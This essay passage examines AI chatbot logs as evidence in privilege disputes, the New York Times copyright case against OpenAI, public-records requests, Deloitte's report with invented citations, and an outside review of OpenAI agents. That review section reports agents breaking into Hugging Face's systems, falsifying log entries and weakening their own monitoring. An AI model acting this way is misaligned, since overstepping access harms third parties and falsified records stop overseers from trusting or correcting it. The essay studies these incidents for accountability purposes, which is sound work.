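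Lawyers disagree about whether these decisions conflict. Perkins Coie considers *Heppner* and *Warner* consistent because Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, while Warner represented herself. The Texas judge saw a conflict and rejected Rakoff's reasoning. Two critics of *Heppner*, Bridget McCormack and Shlomo Klapper, argue that typing into Claude is closer to using an online word processor than to telling another person. Langan and colleagues reply that a model trained on a conversation might later repeat parts of it to a stranger, but accept that the risk may be very small. Their better argument for Rakoff's ruling is that his circuit's precedents protect material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel".

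For an employer, the date of a conversation may matter more than this disagreement. The recruiter's request for a summary on 3 March was routine business, so the work-product doctrine would not cover it. If she asked a chatbot in November to help her answer the complaint, the company could argue that she was preparing for a lawsuit. An opponent could therefore get the March record more easily, and it is also better evidence of how she decided.

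### Twenty million conversations

The largest dispute over chatbot logs is about copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They want to use ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduces their articles. Judges have had to decide which logs OpenAI must keep, how many it must hand over and who may search them, although none of these cases involves reviewing an employee's decision.

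On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" output logs that it would otherwise delete. Days later, she refused to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. OpenAI said the order covered free and most paid accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. If an employee had deleted a work conversation from her private account that summer, OpenAI would have had to keep it. Her employer's ChatGPT Enterprise records could still have expired on schedule. The duty to keep new logs ended in the autumn.

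The publishers asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI, which retained tens of billions, offered a sample of 20 million with personal details removed. In October 2025 it proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The judges held that conversations that reproduced no articles were also relevant because they could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence.

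Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that when one side runs the search, the other side can't check what the search missed. The same problem would arise if the warehouse company offered the rejected applicant "all relevant log entries". A search for his name would miss the system prompt that limited every summary to 80 words, because the prompt doesn't mention him.

Stein accepted that users had privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of personal details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the data. Removing personal details then caused another dispute. In a motion for sanctions against OpenAI, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say that OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the first version. Wang mentioned 15.4 million logs at a hearing, which would mean an average of about 1,230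 redactions per log. She called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January 2026.

Logs can also be kept in a form that is hard to use. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps conversations in searchable tables for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them. They allege that it compressed tens of billions of conversations and deleted billions more after the Times sued. They also allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not readily search its logs, although it had already built tools to do so. They say they learned this only in April 2026, when they questioned an OpenAI employee under oath for a second time.

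OpenAI denies these allegations, and a spokesperson called them "blatantly false", according to O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports that the company defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on producing evidence. In March, Wang had postponed a decision on an earlier sanctions request and ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

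In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)). PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* puts the rate at 0.00012%, or 1.2 per million. Even at that low rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 reproductions.

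The sample may also be skewed. According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI replaced at least 8.7% of the selected conversations, more than a million because it had deleted them and another 731,402 because of a processing error. If the replaced conversations had reproduced articles ten times as often as the rest, keeping them in the sample would have raised the expert's count from 24 cases to about 43.

The choice of what to count may matter more. A search for word-for-word copies misses answers in which ChatGPT looked up an article online and paraphrased it, and the publishers also object to those. The logs also can't show whether the copying was lawful, and the court had not ruled on that when PayAuthors reported the figure.

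### How many cases a reviewer has to open

Most workplace reviewers look for more common faults in far fewer records. Suppose the recruiting assistant omits an important fact from 0.5% of its summaries, and a reviewer checks 100 summaries chosen at random. The chance that none of the 100 has this fault is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the reviewer has about a 39% chance of finding at least one that does.

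If *p* is the share of faulty cases, the number *n* needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For 0.5%, this gives 598 summaries.

| Share of faulty cases | Chance that 100 random cases include one | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

If word-for-word copies occur at the rate OpenAI's expert reported, someone would need to search about 2.5 million conversations to have a 95% chance of finding one. The publishers' demand for millions of logs was therefore more reasonable than it sounds.

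The calculation assumes the reviewer recognises every fault. If she notices only half of them, she needs 1,197 summaries instead of 598. If the company has deleted the CVs, a larger sample won't help.

The sample must also be random, because a company that picks 598 summaries from its most careful recruiter can report that it found no faults without altering any records. But a random sample is a poor way to investigate one complaint, so the reviewer should open the rejected man's file first, then use the sample to find out whether the same thing happened to other applicants.

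### Officials' chatbot histories

Journalists have used public-records laws to read what officials typed into chatbots. In March 2025, New Scientist published ChatGPT conversations it had obtained from the department of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. The department had refused a request for his whole history because it mixed personal and official use, but granted a narrower request for the conversations he had in his official role.

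Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" meant. The records showed whether he used AI and what went in and came out, which are the first two of the five questions. The department said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he received from officials. Checking this would require the briefing papers and drafts from the same weeks. The department had also decided which conversations were official, and New Scientist could not check that decision because it could not see the rest.

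The Washington State cities of Everett and Bellingham released thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to Nate Sanford, a reporter for the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX. City staff had used ChatGPT to draft policy documents and replies to residents, among other things. Emails are public records too, so a reader can compare ChatGPT's draft of a reply with the one the resident received and see what the official changed, which the chat history alone does not show.

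Sanford later reported that a Bellingham employee had asked ChatGPT to write requirements that would exclude a particular company from a software contract. A prompt like that is unusually direct evidence of intent, and the employee would have been unlikely to put it in the official file. But it doesn't show whether the requirements changed who won, which an investigator would need the published requirements, the competing bids and the scores to determine.

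Public-records laws can also cover private accounts, but officials then have more control over what is released. In *Nissen v. Pierce County* (2015), Washington's Supreme Court held that work-related text messages on an official's own phone can be public records. The official searches the phone and can explain under oath why any withheld messages are private. The same reasoning would probably apply to work conversations in a private chatbot account, so the official under scrutiny would be the first to decide which ones to release.

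None of these laws would help the rejected applicant, because the warehouse company is a private business.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment.

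The department had received the report and published it with these faults. Rudge found them without a log, just as lawyers find invented court citations by looking them up. He knew the field well enough to doubt that a colleague had written a book he had not heard of.

After the Australian Financial Review reported his findings, the department put a corrected version of the report online in October. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to give up the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

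According to the new disclosure, the AI tool ran under the department's own licence in its own Microsoft cloud account. The department may therefore have held some record of AI use that Deloitte had not disclosed in the report. Such a record would show where the false references came from only if it included the prompts and answers, and only if Deloitte's staff had produced the references with that tool. Deloitte said it had used the tool for a narrower technical task, checking for gaps in the system's documentation.

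Comparing the two versions gave the most useful evidence about whether the conclusions were justified. Rudge observed that the corrected version replaced some single false references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. If he is right, Deloitte's staff found support for those claims after making them, and the new footnotes do not show research done for the original report. A reviewer could test this by checking the drafts and research notes to see whether anyone had read the real sources before July.

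### METR's review of OpenAI's agents

The largest of these reviews by an outside party came after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and how little of it they could check by hand.

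The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. From these, they reconstructed the order of the main events over several days. The transcripts had rough start and end times but no time for each action, so the investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Hugging Face's own account gave the same date for the end of the break-in as the transcripts did. That agreement is stronger evidence than either record alone, because OpenAI did not control both.

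Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how a test was scored, and less to steal its answers. They based this on reasoning the agents wrote while working, not on explanations written after a complaint. But Anthropic's experiment with hints showed that displayed reasoning can omit things that influenced a model, so the conclusion about motive remains tentative. The agreed scope did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern or how training had produced it.

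The investigators also tested whether their records were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much more precise figure. Many transcripts were missing small parts, so the investigators estimated that they had captured a bit over 90% of the agents' message activity.

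The way OpenAI selected the transcripts also affected what they could show. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection can't show how typical the agents' behaviour was, because it leaves out agents that did nothing suspicious. For the third visit, OpenAI added a set of 1,196 transcripts, which it had chosen with a simpler search for any agent that used the main message channel. Some of these were already in the first set.

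Wijk and colleagues estimated that the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications they found were small and obvious, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI has since reported that agents weakened their own monitoring. Employers therefore can't assume that an agent's log is independent of the agent.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which the model lied to them, but they were not confident that they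 would have caught one.

Someone reviewing a long log through AI summaries thus has the same problem as the recruiter with her 200 applications. To address it, the investigators checked samples by hand, but they found this hard because individual entries made little sense without context. For example, they thought a recurring term in the messages was a project stage until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

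### How independent the reviewers were

OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut that model down. They accepted no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

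OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

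Commenters on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong were divided. One argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite the investigators again. Another complained that OpenAI had restricted the dates and the questions. A third replied that the company had let the investigators return when their first set of records proved inadequate.

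The critics are right about the terms, but because the investigators disclosed them, the report is more useful than an unexplained clean result would be. Readers can see that it is fairly strong on the order of events and weak on anything OpenAI placed out of scope. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and would prefer independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

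The warehouse company would face similar choices on a smaller scale. If the head of recruitment approved the assistant in January, she should not decide in November which log entries a reviewer sees. An auditor from another department, or from outside the company, could have read-only access to the whole morning's records, choose the sample and report what was missing. The auditor would then read about 199 people who had not complained. Confidentiality rules and restricted access would be a better way to protect them than heavy redaction, because removing every employer and date from the CVs would also remove the six years of night shifts.

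The applicant may be able to get part of the record without a reviewer. In the EU, the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. The summary of his CV very likely qualifies, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that even an examiner's comments on an exam script can be the candidate's personal data. California gives job applicants a similar right against larger businesses. If the company still had the summary, he could compare it with page two. He couldn't tell whether the omission was a one-off, because he would not see the other applicants' summaries.

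The recruiter also needs access, since she may lose her job over what the log seems to show. Her manager might see a rejection at 10:31 and no record that she opened the CV. She might know that the database was down that morning and that she had read a printed copy, but she can show that the outage happened only if she is allowed to see the system's records.
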